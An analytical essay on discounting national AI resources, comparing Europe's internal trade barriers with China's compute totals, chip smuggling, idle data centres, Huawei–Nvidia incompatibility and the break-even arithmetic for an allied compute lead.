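Nobody has measured access factors for AI, but estimates from ordinary trade could stand in for them. The best known come from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) 2024 regional outlook for Europe, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Europe's critical points*. Conversable Economist's *Europe's Internal Trade Barriers* (2025) quotes the main finding, that trade costs within Europe in 2020 were equivalent to a 44 percent tariff for the average manufacturing sector and as much as 110 percent for services. Between American states, the figure for manufacturing was 15 percent.

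No European country charges its neighbours such tariffs. Economists infer the costs from how much countries trade with each other compared with how much they sell at home. A common formula for two countries is:

border cost = ((home sales in A × home sales in B) ÷ (A's exports to B × B's exports to A))^(1 ÷ (2 × (σ − 1))) − 1

Here σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between products from different places. If two countries each sell 80 units at home and 20 to the other, the implied border cost is 41 percent when σ is 5 but only 19 percent when σ is 9. When buyers switch more readily, a smaller border cost is enough to keep them buying at home.

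The obstacles are mostly rules and paperwork. In *The Myth of the Single Market*, Garicano (2025) gives the example of building materials that meet EU standards but still need expensive national checks. A care-home company that expands abroad may wait a long time for another country to accept its staff's qualifications.

The main criticism is that the method counts consumer preferences as trade barriers. *Europe’s Internal Tariffs*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, points out that Italians drink mostly Italian wine and the French mostly French. Treating such habits as barriers helps to explain implausible results such as 70 percent for food and 120 percent for textiles. *Claims about the EU’s internal trade barriers are overblown*, by glozematrix, also rejects the headline figures but agrees that the EU is far from a true single market.

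In January 2026, economists at the European Central Bank put the barrier at 67 percent for goods, well above the IMF's figure, and 95 percent for services, somewhat below it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Own Trade Barriers Are Worse Than Trump’s, ECB Finds* (2026). Both institutions find a large barrier, but their estimates for goods differ so much that its size remains uncertain.

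The comparison with American states is more informative than the raw figure, because American states also have different local habits and are often far apart. By the IMF's numbers, trading goods between European countries costs about 25 percent more than trading between American states (1.44 / 1.15 ≈ 1.25). Part of that gap may still come from language and taste.

None of these figures can serve as an access factor for AI. A tariff equivalent is an extra cost and an access factor is a share of a quantity, so a 44 percent tariff equivalent doesn't mean that 44 percent of the goods stay at home. AI trade also works differently. Home bias hardly affects a French cloud company's choice of chip, because the company has no local rival to Nvidia to prefer. And many of the most important barriers in AI are all-or-nothing, such as whether a Singaporean company gets a licence for its chips or whether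 a user in Lyon still had access to Fable 5 in mid-June.

The European estimates do give a reason to doubt factors very close to 1 for anything that needs local approval, such as medical data or a new data centre. These 27 countries have shared a single market for decades and still face sizeable costs at their borders. A coalition without common courts or regulators is unlikely to do better on such things.

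### How much compute does China have?

China's total needs the same test, which is harder to apply because the starting figure is so uncertain. According to 何, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Counting chips alone would overstate its share of computing power by about 80 percent.

Smuggling makes China's total less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, counting each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 percent. If the legal part stays fixed and smuggling varies across Epoch's range,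 China's share runs from about 9 to 17 percent.

The evidence for smuggling is indirect. Researchers used court cases, interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips in China. Epoch AI warns that some chips may appear in both records of diversion and evidence from the resale market. Trade statistics are another clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

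Official secrecy hides more of China's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. It also leaves China out of its chart of planned sites for lack of information.

Chinese companies also use compute outside China, so China's usable total could be larger than its domestic total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that remote access to foreign clouds will give these companies the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is about half the estimated 2 million inside China at the end of 2025.

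The forecast dates from October, before the new US licence rule for data centres that sell large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned companies. If that rule works, much of the expected growth won't happen.

### Idle, scattered and incompatible chips

Some of the compute in China has barely been used. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, counts more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024 and more than 150 completed. It reports that some sites used as little as 20 percent of their capacity. The monthly rent for an H100 server fell about 58 percent, from 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

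If a quarter of China's compute were at sites running at 20 percent of capacity and the rest were fully busy, the country would be using 80 percent of its total. The quarter is an invented figure, since "some sites" could mean a handful or hundreds. Unlike inaccessible chips, idle ones could also serve as a government's reserve, if they are good enough for the work it needs done.

Rhodium describes China's AI infrastructure as already struggling to meet demand by 2026, so a general surplus of chips seems unlikely. Most likely, the unused chips were too weak, too scattered or too far from customers, while good chips in large clusters were scarce. Introl reports that many small companies had also stopped training their own models from scratch because DeepSeek's were efficient. This removed some of the demand that the new sites were meant to serve.

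The size of each data centre matters for training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site. Even with ten sites like Horinger, China would have to link them to approach the capacity of that one American cluster in a single training run.

Linking them is harder when the chips differ. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power by rated speed, but warns that this may not match performance in use. Developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and Huawei's chips use a different one, so a team that moves a large training run from one to the other has to rewrite and test parts of its code. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk also converts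 chips into H100s by their peak speed and cautions that this count does not fully measure what they can do.

If 1 million H100-equivalents are split evenly between Nvidia and Huawei chips, a developer who needs one uniform cluster might be able to use only half of them. The split matters much less for running finished models, because each type of chip can process requests separately.

Chinese companies have found ways around some of this. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, according to JPMorganChase, though the model is behind the frontier. Alibaba found that 17.7 percent of the chips in its model marketplace were serving only 1.35 percent of requests, because rarely used models each had their own chips, so its engineers wrote software that lets many models share a chip. The saving reported in Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* applied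 to the models in a trial, so it can't be extended to all of Alibaba's chips, let alone China's.

In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese laboratories' focus on efficiency partly to weak domestic chips and limited capital. If these laboratories get more from each chip, marking down their compute will overstate how much output they lose.

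China's electricity total should be marked down too. Rhodium estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware by 2030. But Huawei's leading system uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so with Chinese chips that electricity would provide only as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia's. This 60 percent markdown has little effect for now, because China runs short of chips long before it runs short of power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

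### Provinces, people and the national network

Chinese provinces compete for data centres much as American states or European countries do. A new site brings investment and helps local officials meet growth targets, even if a neighbouring province already has spare capacity. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, which suggests that earlier guidance hadn't worked.

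Trade research suggests that China's provincial borders matter. In the early 2000s the economist Sandra Poncet found that trade barriers between Chinese provinces were roughly as large as those between European countries. Her data came from the 1980s and 1990s, before China joined the World Trade Organization and built most of its motorways, so today's barriers may be much lower. No comparable estimate exists for AI inputs.

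Beijing is responding with a national computing network. Its "East Data, West Computing" plan, launched in 2022, directs data centres to eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. In July 2025 Reuters reported that officials also wanted to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028 and sell their spare capacity through a common service. A network can send work from Shanghai to Gansu, but it doesn't make old chips any faster. Customers who need instant answers may also prefer a nearby site.

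In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These measures keep skilled people available to Chinese employers, so they may raise China's usable total in the short run. But they also cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad, and could discourage Chinese scientists in California from returning to China.

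The larger markdown for talent comes from researchers who have already left China. Based on MacroPolo's figures for 2022, anyone who counts China's top researchers by origin should subtract at least 40 percent.

A single government can open up data more easily than any other input. ARI notes that China built a national database of genetic and medical records for research and gives its own organisations access to sensitive data when this suits state aims. Sharing China's data abroad is much harder, because many data exports need prior approval. China also has few data arrangements with other countries, one of which is a pilot scheme with Singapore, while the United States has working agreements with Europe and several Asian partners.

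### Which frictions can one government remove?

China's clearest advantage is in building things. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a system that can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital with a unity that democracies rarely match. ARI points out that China has twice as many kilometres of high-speed railway as all other countries combined. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a new data centre can wait up to ten years for a grid connection. The wait is up to seven years in Germany and Northern Virginia, and more than five around Tokyo.

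By contrast, a democracy can drop legal barriers as fast as it imposed them. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. Any allied government could shorten its licence queue or issue more visas without asking the others, provided its own parliament and courts agreed. Changes that need several governments to act together, such as creating a common European market for capital, are slower.

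Neither system can create software by government order. Beijing can tell state companies to buy Huawei chips, but engineers still need years to make programs run as well on them as they do on Nvidia's. Beijing also can't end the shortage of high-bandwidth memory by decree. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Rivalry between provinces has outlasted several campaigns against it, even though it looks easier for Beijing to fix, because local officials still gain from having their own projects.

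China can therefore probably remove physical frictions faster, but it can't control its most serious one. The evidence is much better for chips than for the rest. Customs records and company accounts provide some check on chip numbers, but the figures for idle data centres come largely from press reports and a few companies' claims. There is no independent measurement of how much the national network has changed.

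### Using both markdowns

Putting a discount on both sides changes how far the allied total can fall before the coalition loses its lead:

break-even discount = 1 − (1 − China's discount) ÷ coalition's lead

In manufacturing, the coalition's total is 1.5 times China's, so a 33 percent discount would erase its lead if China's total were not discounted. That break-even discount rises to 43 percent if China's total is discounted by 15 percent, and to 53 percent if it is discounted by 30 percent. A moderate error in China's discount can therefore change which side appears to be ahead.

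The same error hardly matters for installed compute. If the allies have 90 units and China has 10, the allied total would have to fall by 89 percent to equal China's. If foreign clouds add half to China's usable compute, bringing it to 15 units, the allied total would still have to fall by 83 percent. The United States alone, with 72 units, would have almost five times as much as China.
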